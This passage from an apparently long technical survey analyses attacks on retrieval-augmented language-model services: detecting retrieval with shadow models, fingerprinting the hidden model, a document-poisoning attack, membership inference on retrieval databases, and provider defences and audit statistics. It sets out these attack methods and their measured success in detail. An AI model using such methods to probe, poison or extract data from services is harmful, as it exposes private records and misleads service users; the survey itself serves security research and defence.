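| Mistral-7B | 32.25% | 37.58% |
| GPT-4o | 43.48% | 42.54% |

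GPT-4o must have been right on at least 32% of the questions that LLaMA-2-7B got wrong or declined. Retrieval raised LLaMA-2-7B's score by 20 points, so by this measure, changing the model made more difference than adding a database.

Models with similar scores can also answer different questions correctly. LLaMA-3-8B and GPT-3.5-Turbo score less than two points apart, but their scores are consistent with having no correct answers in common.

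GPT-4o was right more often without documents than any of the other five models were with them, and it was in the pool whenever one of those models was the target. When a retrieval service found a correct answer, GPT-4o may often have given the same answer from memory, which would hide the retrieval. This could be one reason accuracy on HotpotQA was so close to chance.

When GPT-4o was the target, the test may have made the opposite errors. GPT-4o's plain service would often give correct answers that no weaker model could match, and the test would classify them as retrieval. If its retrieval service declined to respond because the passages lacked the answer, a weaker model in the pool had probably declined too, and the test would classify that response as plain. Together these errors could explain why accuracy was below chance. Jiang and colleagues don't publish the individual scores that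 would confirm this.

Models also differ in how often they decline questions they can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compares models on questions they should decline. DeepSeek's R1 Distill, a reasoning model built on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, declined 46% of them, while Llama 3.3 70B declined 66%. Their accuracy on answerable questions was nearly the same, at 81% and 78%. A shadow can therefore match a target's accuracy on answerable questions and still be a poor reference for the questions that neither can answer.

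A question about Minecraft shows how far such answers can diverge. Thakur and colleagues asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The correct answer is 4, but the item was too new to be in their database. Without retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B gave a made-up figure of 8. With retrieval, it declined to answer. Qwen3 32B, also with retrieval, answered that the item didn't exist and provided 0 points. If the service ran Llama with retrieval, a Llama shadow without retrieval would answer 8, and the mismatch with the service's refusal would reveal the retrieval. A different shadow that readily declines when it lacks an answer would match the refusal, so the retrieval would stay hidden.

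These differences may shrink as models grow. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts and separated facts a model had never stored from facts it had stored but failed to recall. Larger models had far fewer missing facts, but even the strongest still failed to recall some facts they had stored. So two models may both store a fact while only one recalls it for a given question.

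### How alike are different models?

Several studies have found that models from different developers resemble one another more than one might expect. This seems at first to help the attacker, because the more the shadow resembles the target, the smaller the part of the distance between them that has nothing to do with retrieval.

Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models are, the more often they choose the same wrong answer, even after accounting for a shared developer or architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

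All of these were multiple-choice questions. A model that has to pick from a list can't decline in its own words or name someone who isn't listed, so agreement is easier than in a free-text answer.

*The One-Word Census* avoids that problem by letting models answer with any word. The 105 models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and the most common answer made up 58% of responses to the median prompt. Because any tree is a correct answer, this agreement reflects preferences and doesn't show that the models learned the same facts. DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base model, but their most common answers still differed for 40 of the 96 prompts. Parikh attributes these differences to training after the base model, so an attacker who identifies only the base may still pick a poor shadow model.

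For longer answers, the best-known evidence is the high similarity between different models' answers in *Artificial Hivemind*. Jiang, Chai and colleagues compared this similarity with that of answers to unrelated prompts, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too easy to exceed, since any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

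The researchers compared pairs of answers from the original study that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real resemblance remains.

The objection also matters for detecting retrieval. A similarity of 0.75 between two models may mean only that both answered the question. A retrieval service also answers the question, so its scores would rise for the same reason. The attacker needs a gap between plain and retrieval scores, and high similarity between models doesn't guarantee one.

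### Would growing similarity help the attacker?

The evidence that models are becoming more alike is mixed. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, using the same embedding model as RAG-ID. On a task of listing unusual uses for common objects, the average similarity between models from different developers rose from about 0.50 to above 0.60. On 100 prompts from real users, it rose only from about 0.66 to just under 0.68. Parikh found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models had moved towards the common answers over successive releases, while some recent Claude models had moved away. There was no overall trend once small models were separated from large ones.

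Making the shadow more similar to the target would help the attacker most if the two models came to share errors. If both give the same wrong answer, the target probably wasn't using a document that contained the right one. Shared errors raise the plain scores and affect the retrieval scores much less.

The test detects little when the reference models can already answer the question, and in a surrogate pool only one model has to be able to. On the Colombian law questions, the best of 15 models answered 90.5% correctly, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A retrieval service's correct answer would therefore almost always have matched one from the pool, although lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions inflate the 98.4% figure.

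As models grow more similar, a different shadow can at best work as well as an identical one, which works only on questions where the documents change the answer. There are fewer such questions as models fill the same gaps in their knowledge. Differences in knowledge hardly matter for questions about private or very recent documents, but the copper horse armor answers show that differences in how models respond when they don't know the answer still matter.

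### Why did accuracy rise when the attacker knew less?

None of this explains why average accuracy in the RAG-ID experiments rose from 61% with only the model unknown to 81% with the database unknown as well. Jiang and colleagues tentatively attribute the increase to more diverse questions, which came from two other datasets instead of the database's own.

Two results narrow the possible explanations. When the target was LLaMA-2-13B and the service searched HotpotQA, the attack was 51.25% accurate on HotpotQA's own questions. When the service searched MS MARCO instead, accuracy averaged 99.19% across two question sets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. If the attacker voted on each set separately, accuracy on the HotpotQA questions must have been at least 98.38%, because accuracy on Natural Questions couldn't exceed 100%.

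A plain service has no database, so its answers to the HotpotQA questions were the same in both experiments, apart from sampling noise, as were the pool's. Only the retrieval service's answers and the threshold changed. If each vote used one set of questions, variety within a vote can't explain the improvement. Variety across databases could still have helped through the threshold, which the attacker averaged over two databases instead of taking from one.

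Another explanation, which Jiang and colleagues neither propose nor test, is that the retrieval service refuses questions its database doesn't cover, as its prompt requires when the passages lack the answer. If the models in the pool try to answer those questions, the refusal stands out.

Several findings fit this conjecture. Thakur and colleagues found that models admitted ignorance more often with retrieval, and the increase was significant in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. When they told models to answer only from the passages, the models also declined many questions they should have been able to answer. The conjecture would also explain why the test worked best on the six older models when the service searched MS MARCO, the only case in which both sets of questions came from Wikipedia-based datasets.

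Jiang and colleagues also identified which of three databases a service used 66% of the time by asking one question from each dataset and choosing the dataset whose question was most similar to its answer. Refusals would produce that pattern, because "I don't know" resembles few questions. But GPT-5 doesn't fit, since its accuracy was lowest with MS MARCO.

The larger difficulty is that a refusal stands out only if no model in the pool refuses too. HotpotQA questions were hard for all six models, so at least one model in the pool probably refused quite often. When both the retrieval service and a pool model refuse, the conjecture works only if their refusals differ in wording. They may, because models don't always keep to a prescribed phrase. In the Minecraft experiment, Gemma 4 31B began its refusal with "The provided context does not contain the answer," which a model without documents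 would have little reason to say.

Changing the threshold may also be enough by itself. In the invented example, it raised accuracy after a vote from 51% to 75%, although the answers stayed the same. The jump could be larger if the two sets of scores overlapped less and the original threshold was badly placed.

Three checks would help to separate these explanations. The table shows what each one predicts if it is the only cause.

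| Check | Variety of questions | Refusals | Better threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out all questions that the target refused | Improvement remains | Improvement disappears | Improvement remains |
| Apply the averaged threshold to the database's own questions | No improvement | No improvement | Improvement appears |
| Mix questions from several datasets that the database can answer, with the old threshold | Improvement appears | No improvement | No improvement |

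The first two need only the answers that Jiang and colleagues have already collected. But leaving out refusals removes different questions for the plain and retrieval services, which changes the questions the test compares. A cleaner experiment, already suggested for the identical shadow, would use an instruction that lets the model draw on its own knowledge. If accuracy then dropped towards 61%, refusals would be the likely cause of the 81%, which would apply only to services whose instructions make the model decline after a failed search.

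## Identifying the model, avoiding the shadow and defending the service

With an unknown database, the embedding test averaged 98.4% accuracy when the shadow was identical to the target and 80.7% when the attacker had to use a pool of other models. An attacker who doesn't know the target model could therefore gain a lot of accuracy by first identifying it and using it as the shadow.

### Identifying a model from its answers

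Identifying the model behind a service is called fingerprinting. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presented an early tool that sends eight fixed queries to a service, then identifies the model using a small neural network trained on answers from known models. A useful query gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from one model under different system prompts and sampling settings. Requests that models should refuse make good queries because models word their refusals differently, and the system prompt has little effect on the wording. Asking a model for its name is less reliable. Some open models gave their name as ChatGPT, probably because their developers had trained them on its answers.

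LLMmap identified the correct version out of 42 with 95.3% accuracy, and with about 90% accuracy using three queries. Accuracy was 81.2% for models that were not in the network's training data but were in its reference database.

Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) later ran a much harder test in *AdaptPrint*, putting 12 models behind 18 different system prompts and trying to identify each from 27 candidates. LLMmap was right in 36.6% of cases and the method from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) in 48.1%. Their own method, AdaptPrint, was right in 80.6%, at an average cost of about four cents per service.

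AdaptPrint asks the service and every candidate model the same question on the service's own subject. It then gives each candidate the first part of the service's answer to continue, and asks the service and the candidates a follow-up question. It picks the candidate whose texts are most similar to the service's in meaning and phrasing. A long extract from the service's answer carries traces of its system prompt, so the candidates can imitate the service without seeing the prompt. Questions on the service's subject are also less likely to be noticed. A filter for off-topic questions rejected 3 of AdaptPrint's 54 queries, compared with 133 of LLMmap's 144.

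Identifying only the vendor is easier than identifying the exact model. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a classifier that tells five vendors apart with 97% accuracy from text alone. But a vendor's models can differ widely in knowledge, so the attacker would still have several possible shadow models.

Neither fingerprinting study shows how well its method works on a service that actually searches. About a fifth of LLMmap's simulated services used either a retrieval prompt or a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and the retrieval prompts contained randomly chosen passages. AdaptPrint identified at least 8 of the 12 models under each of its 18 system prompts, two of which were retrieval templates.

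### RAG-ID's model and database inference

Jiang and colleagues also tried to identify the model themselves. They sent questions to a retrieval service, kept those it answered with "I don't know," and put them to six candidate models without retrieval. They then chose the candidate whose answers were most similar to the service's. They reasoned that if a service can't answer a question even with documents, its model probably can't answer it without them either.

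This method identified the correct model 23.83% of the time with one question and 36.04% with twenty, compared with 16.67% for guessing. It probably did poorly partly because all six models receive the same refusal phrase, so several candidates can match the service's answer exactly. The reasoning behind the method is also weak, because irrelevant passages can make a model decline a question it could otherwise answer.

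The method can't supply the shadow model that the retrieval test needs, because Jiang and colleagues define it only for services they have already classified as using retrieval. An attacker would therefore have to detect retrieval before using the method to identify the model. The method might also work on services without retrieval, since their refusals depend only on the model and its instructions, but the experiments covered only services with retrieval.

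LLMmap and AdaptPrint avoid this circular dependency because they don't require the attacker to know whether the service retrieves documents. They do need different questions from the retrieval test, because documents should affect the answers to fingerprinting questions as little as possible, while a retrieval question is useful only if documents change the answer.

Jiang and colleagues' method for identifying the database doesn't need a shadow model. Its accuracy was 66% with one question per dataset, 68.66% with five and 66.91% with twenty, so asking more questions hardly helped. A private library is unlikely to be on an attacker's list of candidates. Knowing the database also adds little when the shadow model is identical to the target.

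### How accurate does identification have to be?

Suppose the attacker identifies the model correctly with probability *q* and uses the result as the only shadow. With the database unknown, the expected accuracy of the retrieval test is roughly

q × 98.4% + (1 − q) × w,

where *w* is the accuracy with a wrong shadow. Jiang and colleagues don't report *w*, so the table assumes that a wrong shadow is no better than guessing, at 50%.

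| Identification method | Correct model | Expected accuracy of the retrieval test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing among six models | 16.7% | 58% |
| RAG-ID, twenty questions | 36.0% | 67% |
| LLMmap, in the AdaptPrint experiments | 36.6% | 68% |
| AdaptPrint | 80.6% | 89% |
| LLMmap, in its own experiments | 95.3% | 96% |

On this assumption, identification must be right about 63% of the time to beat the pool's 80.7%. The figures combine experiments on different models, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that AdaptPrint would be accurate enough to help and that RAG-ID's own method would not.

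The attacker could build the surrogate pool from AdaptPrint's five best candidates instead of a single guess, since those five included the right model 92.1% of the time. A plain service would then usually have a close match in the pool. The other four shadows would still sometimes produce the answer that a retrieval service had looked up, which would hide the retrieval. Jiang and colleagues always left the target out of the pool, so their results don't show how well this would work.

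AdaptPrint can also report that no candidate fits. It accepts the best candidate only if its score is far enough above the runner-up's. Requiring a larger gap rejects more unknown models, but also more correct matches. After a rejection, the attacker could fall back on a general pool.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CPA-RAG*, describe a poisoning attack with a similar fallback. The attacker uses LLMmap to find the target's model family and chooses a shadow from that family. If this fails, or the attacker can't query the service, the shadow is Alibaba's Qwen-Max. The attacker uses the shadow to check whether a false document makes a model give the answer the attacker wants.

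Successful fingerprinting raised the attack's success rate from 91% to 96% against GPT-5.5, from 94% to 97% against DeepSeek-V3 and from 94% to 98% against Qwen-Max. If the default shadow in this comparison was Qwen-Max, as in the main experiments, it already matched the Qwen-Max target, so the four-point gain there must have another cause.

Using a poor shadow model lowers this attack's success by only a few points, probably because a document that misleads one model often misleads another. Detecting retrieval requires a closer match, because the shadow has to approximate the target's answer to each question.

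### Using the service as its own reference

An attacker can avoid the shadow with RAG-ID's two self-comparison methods, which repeat each question with either an instruction to disregard any documents or an irrelevant subject meant to mislead the search. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's model, because the service is compared with itself, but accuracy across the 18 combinations of model and question set averaged only 68.2% for the instruction and 60.3% for the irrelevant subject. The table shows why the instruction did poorly on HotpotQA, giving the average similarity between each service's answers with and without it.

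| Model | Plain service | Retrieval service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The method needs high values in the first column and low values in the second, and only LLaMA-2-7B comes close. A plain service has no documents to disregard, but the extra text can still change its answer. With LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the extra text changed the plain answers more than the retrieval answers. Mistral-7B's retrieval answers barely changed, which suggests that the model mostly kept using the documents.

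The instruction also becomes part of the search query, so the service may retrieve different passages. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this effect but leave it out of their analysis. The misleading subject, by contrast, may fail to change which passages the service retrieves, because the altered query still contains the original question.

An identical shadow avoids these problems because it receives the original question and has no documents to ignore. The attacker controls the shadow's input, but can only try to influence how the target uses its documents.

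Self-comparison also requires a known model. Jiang and colleagues set the thresholds using the target's own model and database. An attacker who didn't know the model would have to borrow a threshold from other models, and the table shows that it could fit the target badly. A threshold of 0.6 lies between the two averages for LLaMA-2-7B, but would probably flag most of LLaMA-2-13B's plain answers.

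As a control, the attacker could also make several harmless changes to the question, measure how much the answers vary, and check whether a change that targets retrieval has a larger effect. This would reduce the risk of mistaking a model's sensitivity to wording for retrieval. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar correction to test whether one model derives from another. It measures each change in a model's answers relative to that model's average change, then compares the two models.

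An attacker could also make the search itself produce a recognisable result. Garra and colleagues construct queries that lead one embedding model to retrieve passages on a chosen topic, then use the service's answer to check whether all the passages are on that topic. They use this to identify the embedding model in services they already assume use retrieval. A plain service has no passages to describe, so a consistent match would also be evidence of retrieval. The attacker would first need to measure how often plain services produce a match by chance.

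### What can a provider do?

Jiang and colleagues tested two defences against the classifier that uses token probabilities. Temperature scaling, which makes the probabilities more even or less even, had almost no effect. It keeps their order, so the classifier could probably still use much of the pattern.

Label smoothing lowered the classifier's accuracy by "more than 20%", which could mean percentage points or a relative drop. An accuracy of 75% would fall below 55% in the first case and below 60% in the second, so the defence would be substantial either way. Label smoothing is normally a training method that teaches a model to be less certain of the most likely token, so a provider that rents its model from another company may be unable to apply it.

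Withholding token probabilities is simpler and stops this classifier, but it also removes information that customers may need, for example to audit for model substitution. The embedding test uses only the text, so neither label smoothing nor withholding probabilities is likely to stop it. Jiang and colleagues did not test any defence against it.

A retrieval service that varied the style of its answers would still look like a retrieval service, because random changes usually move an answer further from the shadow's. The variation would protect the service only if many plain services also varied their style, so that the attacker could no longer tell the two groups apart.

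A dishonest provider could make a service without retrieval pass a customer's test for retrieval. Giving the service an unusual style or making it refuse often could push its answers away from any shadow model's. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of retrieval if the provider expects to be tested.

To hide retrieval, a provider would have to make its answers more like those the model gives without retrieval. It could search only when the model's confidence is low, or let the model answer from what it learned in training when the search finds nothing useful. The second option would remove many of the refusals that make retrieval easy to detect, but might lead to more invented answers. On questions that only the database can answer, the provider can't remove the difference without losing the benefit of retrieval.

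Hiding which model the service uses would help indirectly, since it would force the attacker to use a pool of shadow models. Pasquini and colleagues tried this defence against LLMmap. They flagged answers that named a model or vendor, or that contained typical refusal phrases, and replaced them with a fixed sentence or an answer from a randomly chosen model. Either replacement cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. When the attacker switched to other kinds of queries, accuracy returned to about its previous level. The attacker also reached about 90% accuracy with up to 30 ordinary requests, such as summarising a paragraph. A provider can't block such requests without making the service useless.

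Switching between several models is harder to counter. AdaptPrint assumes that the same model answers throughout a session, and the retrieval test would need a suitable shadow for each model. But the provider would have to accept differences in quality between the models.

### Disclosing retrieval

A provider can also disclose that it uses retrieval. That fact is hard to keep secret, and disclosing it lets customers check the cited passages instead of relying on a statistical test. Showing the passages need not reveal much more about the system. Garra and colleagues identified the embedding model in 94.3% of attempts when they could see the top three passages in no particular order, compared with 92.5% from the generated answers alone. With the full ranking, they identified it every time, so a provider has some reason not to publish the ranking.

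Disclosure does let an attacker skip the first step of a poisoning attack, but the provider can compensate by controlling what enters the database. In the CPA-RAG experiments, against a defence that combines evidence across the retrieved passages, the attack succeeded 13% of the time when one of five passages was malicious and 97% of the time when all five were. Preventing an outsider from adding many documents on one subject would therefore protect users more than hiding the search.

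### What may an auditor conclude?

Many providers don't disclose whether they use retrieval, so an auditor may have to infer it. As in the earlier scan of 1,000 services, how likely a positive result is to be correct depends on how common retrieval is. Jiang and colleagues cite a figure of more than 30% of use cases for enterprise applications. Suppose 30% of services use retrieval and the test has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. Its accuracy is then 80%, about the average when both the model and the database are unknown.

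Out of 1,000 services, 300 use retrieval and the test flags 240 of them. It also flags 140 of the 700 plain services. The probability that a flagged service really uses retrieval is

240 / (240 + 140) = 63%.

More than a third of the positive results are therefore wrong. A negative result is more reliable in this case, because the test clears 560 plain services and misses only 60 retrieval services. The table shows how both probabilities change with the share of services that use retrieval.

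| Services using retrieval | Positive result is right | Negative result is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 97% |
| 30% | 63% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 97% | 31% |

The last row could describe providers that advertise retrieval, if nine in ten of them are honest. A negative result would then be wrong 69% of the time, so an auditor who accused every provider with a negative result would mostly accuse honest ones.

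Repeating the test helps if the errors are independent. If they are, and 30% of services use retrieval, two positive results in a row would be right 87% of the time. But if a false positive came from a poor shadow, a second run with the same shadow would probably repeat it, so the auditor should change the shadow as well as the questions.

If the provider cooperates, the auditor can do without a shadow model by adding a document with an invented fact to the database and then asking the service about that fact. No model could have learned the fact in training, so a correct answer would be strong evidence that the service had retrieved the document.

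## Shadow models in attacks on the contents of a retrieval database

An outsider usually can't add documents to a service's retrieval database, but may want to know whether it contains a document they hold. A patient might suspect that a medical service searches their records, or a publisher might suspect that a company's assistant searches the publisher's books without a licence. Testing whether the document is there is membership inference applied to a retrieval database.

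Attackers who target the contents of a retrieval database normally assume that the service uses retrieval. They also have the full text of the document, so they can ask about details that few other sources contain. Some of their attacks use a shadow model to answer questions about a document or to supply training examples for a classifier. A shadow used in these ways can differ from the target with much less harm to the attack than in RAG-ID, which is so sensitive to an unknown target model because its shadow has to predict the target's plain answers.

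### A shadow that supplies the correct answers

*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents the Interrogation Attack, which tests whether a document is in the database by asking the service 30 yes/no questions about it. GPT-4o writes the questions and a one-sentence description of the document's topic. The attacker puts this description before each question to help the service's search find the document if it is there. For a paper about a proximity sensor for spherical robots, one query mentions the sensor and then asks whether a sealed outer shell is characteristic of such robots. The service has to answer "Yes," "No" or "I don't know."

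The shadow is GPT-4o-mini. The attacker gives it the document together with each question and treats its answers as the correct ones. The score compares them with the target's answers:

S = (1/n) Σ ( 1[r_i = g_i] − λ × 1[r_i = "I don't know"] ).

Here *r_i* is the target's answer to question *i*, *g_i* is the shadow's, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The attacker chooses λ, the penalty for an "I don't know." Naseh and colleagues consider that response a stronger sign of a missing document than a wrong answer. To set a threshold, the attacker runs the test on similar documents known not to be in the database.

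Suppose λ is 1. If the database contains the document, the target might answer 27 questions correctly, answer 2 wrongly and decline 1, for a score of (27 − 1)/30 = 0.87. Without the document, it might answer 10 correctly, answer 5 wrongly and decline 15, for a score of −0.17.

The experiments used three collections of scientific and medical documents and four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each collection, the researchers tested 1,000 documents that were in the database and 1,000 that were not. The AUC ranged from 0.927, for Llama 3.1 8B on the TREC-COVID collection, to 0.995, for Phi-4 on SCIDOCS. Results varied more at a 1% false positive rate, where the attack found between 26% and 91% of the tested documents that were in the database.

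Naseh and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it belongs to a different family from all four targets, as their attacker isn't supposed to know the target's model. They didn't measure how the choice of shadow affected the results. In a pilot on 500 TREC-COVID documents, they used Llama 3.1 8B as both shadow and target and reported a success rate of 90.7%. In the main experiment, with GPT-4o-mini as the shadow, accuracy against Llama 3.1 8B on TREC-COVID was 83.9%. But the pilot also used a different retriever, so the change of shadow may not explain any of the difference.

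A simple calculation suggests that the shadow's accuracy matters more than its resemblance to the target. Suppose the shadow gives the wrong answer to a share *e* of the questions, and leave aside "I don't know." A target that is right on a share *p* of the questions then agrees with the shadow on a share

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e,

provided that the two models make their mistakes independently. If the target is right on a share *p₁* of the questions with the document and *p₀* without it, the gap between the two scores is

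(p₁ − p₀)(1 − 2e).

If a target answers 95% of questions correctly with the document and 55% without it, its rate of agreement with a perfect shadow differs by 40 points between the two cases. If the shadow gets 10% of the answers wrong, the gap shrinks to 32 points, regardless of which company made the shadow. A shadow that resembles the target could still help a little, because if both models misread the same sentences, they will agree more often when the document is in the database.

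### When the target already knows the answer

A correct answer shows that the target had the information, but not where it came from. Naseh and colleagues traced most false positives either to a similar document in the database that answered the questions just as well, or to the target's model being able to answer without any document. Llama 3.1 correctly answered 23 of the 30 questions about one absent document from the NFCorpus collection without retrieving anything. If it got the other seven wrong without declining any, its score would be 0.77, close to the 0.87 in the example for a document that was present.

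The shadow model can't correct for this because it supplies only the right answers, not an estimate of what the target would answer without the document. An obvious remedy would be to ask an identical model the same questions without retrieval and subtract its score from the target's.

That would not work for every model, though. When Naseh and colleagues tested documents that were not in the database, Gemma 2 and Phi-4 scored about the same with and without retrieval, but Llama 3.1 scored clearly lower with it. Unrelated passages apparently stopped it from giving answers it could otherwise give. A copy of Llama 3.1 without retrieval would therefore overestimate the service's score when a document is missing, and subtracting the copy's score could hide documents that are in the database.

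The ideal reference for membership inference is the same service with one document removed from its database. An outsider could approximate it only by imitating both the retrieval system and the model.

The form of the questions also affects false positives. A target that guesses has a 50% chance of getting a yes/no question right. *E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) mixes true/false questions with fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice ones, which are harder to guess. The questions cover details such as dates, definitions and section numbers. The attacker takes the correct answers from the document when creating the questions, so doesn't need a separate shadow model to answer them.

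### A shadow of the whole retrieval system

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *S-RAG*, did build a stand-in for the entire retrieval system. Their method is meant for people who want to check whether a service is using their texts without permission. As in the classic shadow-model attack, the auditor first creates examples with known labels, here by putting some of a collection of other texts in the shadow system's database and leaving the rest out. The auditor then processes each text as follows:

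1. The auditor splits the text in half and asks the shadow system to continue the first half.
2. GPT-2 XL identifies the words in the second half that are hardest to predict. In the cheaper version of the method, the auditor tests a quarter of the words.
3. For each of these words, the auditor gives the shadow system all the text before it and records the probability of the actual word.
4. The auditor divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals and counts how many of the probabilities fall into each.

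The auditor trains a classifier on these ten counts to tell whether a text was in the shadow's database, then collects the same counts from the target and applies the classifier to them.

With LLaMA-3-8B as the target's model, the AUC was 0.983 on patient-doctor conversations and 0.942 on Reddit travel posts. The AUC was almost the same with GPT-4o-mini. Zeng and colleagues then changed one part of the shadow system at a time.

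| Shadow system | AUC, medical conversations | AUC, travel posts |
|---|---|---|
| Same models as the target | 0.983 | 0.942 |
| Different language model | 0.968 | 0.918 |
| Different embedding model | 0.987 | 0.946 |

Changing the language model lowered the AUC by 0.015 on one dataset and 0.024 on the other. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and depends on the classifier's decisions, also fell, by less than 0.02. The decision rule learned from one model therefore still worked on the other. Changing the database also had little effect. A shadow system filled with questions about Amazon products still gave an AUC above 0.9 on the medical conversations.

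The paper is inconsistent about which model was the target in this comparison. In the text it is GPT-4o-mini, but the scores for identical models match those given elsewhere for LLaMA-3. Either way, the test covers one pair of models, the only two in the study.

S-RAG probably still works when the shadow and target models differ because most models respond to the document in the same way. The next word becomes much easier to predict when the prompt contains the passage that the model has to continue. RAG-ID's token-probability classifier also learned from other models but transferred poorly, probably because retrieval alone doesn't shift the probabilities in a consistent direction. A classifier trained on shadow outputs may therefore not work on another model.

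S-RAG's main practical limit is that it needs the service to return token probabilities. Defences can also weaken the attack more than a mismatched shadow model does. When the service paraphrased queries before searching, the AUC on the travel posts fell from 0.942 to 0.796, about six times the drop from changing the language model.

### Estimating probabilities that the service hides

If a service returns only text, an attacker may still be able to estimate the missing probabilities with a shadow model. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) tests this on services that store examples, each containing a text, a question about it and the answer. When a user submits a new text and question, the service finds the stored example with the most similar text and adds it to the prompt as a demonstration.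 The attacker wants to know whether a particular example is in the database.

The attacker sends the opening words of the example's text to both the target and the shadow, asks each for the next word, and repeats this with longer openings. An embedding model measures how similar each predicted word is to the real one. Because the shadow runs on the attacker's own computer, the attacker can also see the log-probability it assigns to the real word. The attacker fits a regression that predicts this log-probability from the similarity, then applies it to the target's words to estimate the log-probabilities that the service hides. The average of these estimates indicates membership.

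The shadow model thus gives the attacker a way to convert similarity to probability. The two models must be somewhat alike for the conversion to hold for the target as well, but they don't need to predict the same words.

Kulkarni and colleagues also designed an attack without a shadow. The attacker cuts the text short after *i* words but still asks the full question. A target that can answer before it has seen the relevant part of the text has probably found the complete example in its database. The score is

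ℓ = Σ f(P_i, a) / i,

where *P_i* is the target's answer after *i* words, *a* is the correct answer and *f* measures their similarity. Dividing by *i* gives the earliest answers the most weight. For a 500-word text, the first 50 openings carry about two-thirds of the total.

The table gives the AUC of both attacks on NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles. The attacker had only a paraphrase of each stored text. The shadow model was Pythia-160m, which has 160 million parameters.

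| Target model | Share of openings used | With shadow | Without shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 10% | 0.886 | 0.798 |
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 100% | 0.893 | 0.887 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10% | 0.862 | 0.783 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 100% | 0.847 | 0.864 |

The shadow model mainly reduced the number of queries needed. With a tenth of the openings, it raised the AUC by about 0.08 or 0.09, but with all of them the two attacks performed about equally well. Using every opening takes one query per word, which could be hundreds for a single article.

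Using a shadow model from the target's family gave no visible advantage. The shadow is from the same family as the Pythia target, but the attack did at least as well on Gemma when it used 10% or 100% of the openings. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried two other shadows, and the AUC changed little in most cases. The true positive rate at low false positive rates varied more, especially on NewsQA, and no shadow was best in every case.

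These results don't show whether an attacker could choose a good threshold. To classify the scores, the researchers trained a classifier on labelled scores from the target itself, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Using a different shadow model might therefore reduce the attack's accuracy more in practice than the AUC suggests.

### Using an altered document as the reference

The attack by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *DCMI*, needs no shadow because it compares the target with itself. The attacker quotes the document and asks the service whether it is right, yes or no. A "yes" alone is weak evidence, since similar documents in the database can also make the text look correct. The attacker therefore asks again with a slightly altered version, in which another language model has replaced about 6% of the words with their opposites. If the service returns probabilities, the score is

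P("Yes" | original) − P("Yes" | altered).

If the service stores the exact document, the probability of "Yes" might fall from 0.9 to 0.3 after the alteration, a score of 0.6, because the stored text now contradicts the quotation. If the database holds only similar documents, the probability might fall from 0.7 to 0.65, a score of 0.05. The subtraction removes most of the support that comes from similar documents. If the service returns only text, without probabilities, the attacker concludes that the document is present when the alteration changes the answer from "Yes" to "No."

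Gao and colleagues tested attackers with different amounts of information. The best-informed attacker could see token probabilities and already had 1,000 documents from the database. Against a service running Flan-T5, this attacker reached an AUC of 0.974. Across five retrieval systems, its accuracy averaged 74% on medical conversations and 73% on TREC-COVID. An attacker who saw only text averaged 69% and 68%, respectively.

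The text-only attack was 61.9% accurate on Dify and 74.2% on MaxKB, two platforms that companies use to build retrieval services. In the main experiments, omitting the altered question lowered the AUC by about 7 points, so the target's second answer was a useful reference.

DCMI looks only for a change from "yes" to "no" that the attacker has provoked, whereas RAG-ID's self-comparison methods can mistake any change in the answer for a sign of retrieval.

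It doesn't solve the problem of prior knowledge, however. A model that learned the document's facts in training could also accept the original and reject the altered version. The attacker would then wrongly conclude that the document was in the database.

### Using the document to check the answers

Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, also did without a shadow model. Their attack, MEntA, uses five open questions that the service can answer in full sentences, each about a different part of the document. As in the Interrogation Attack, each query begins with a summary to help the search.

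The attacker then splits each answer into sentences and checks them against the document with a small model trained for natural language inference. This model estimates whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The score is

S = (1/n) Σ (supported_i − declined_i),

where *supported_i* is 1 if at least one sentence in answer *i* follows from the document, and *declined_i* is 1 if the answer contains a refusal. The inference model is also a second model, but it only compares two texts that the attacker already has. It doesn't have to approximate the target.

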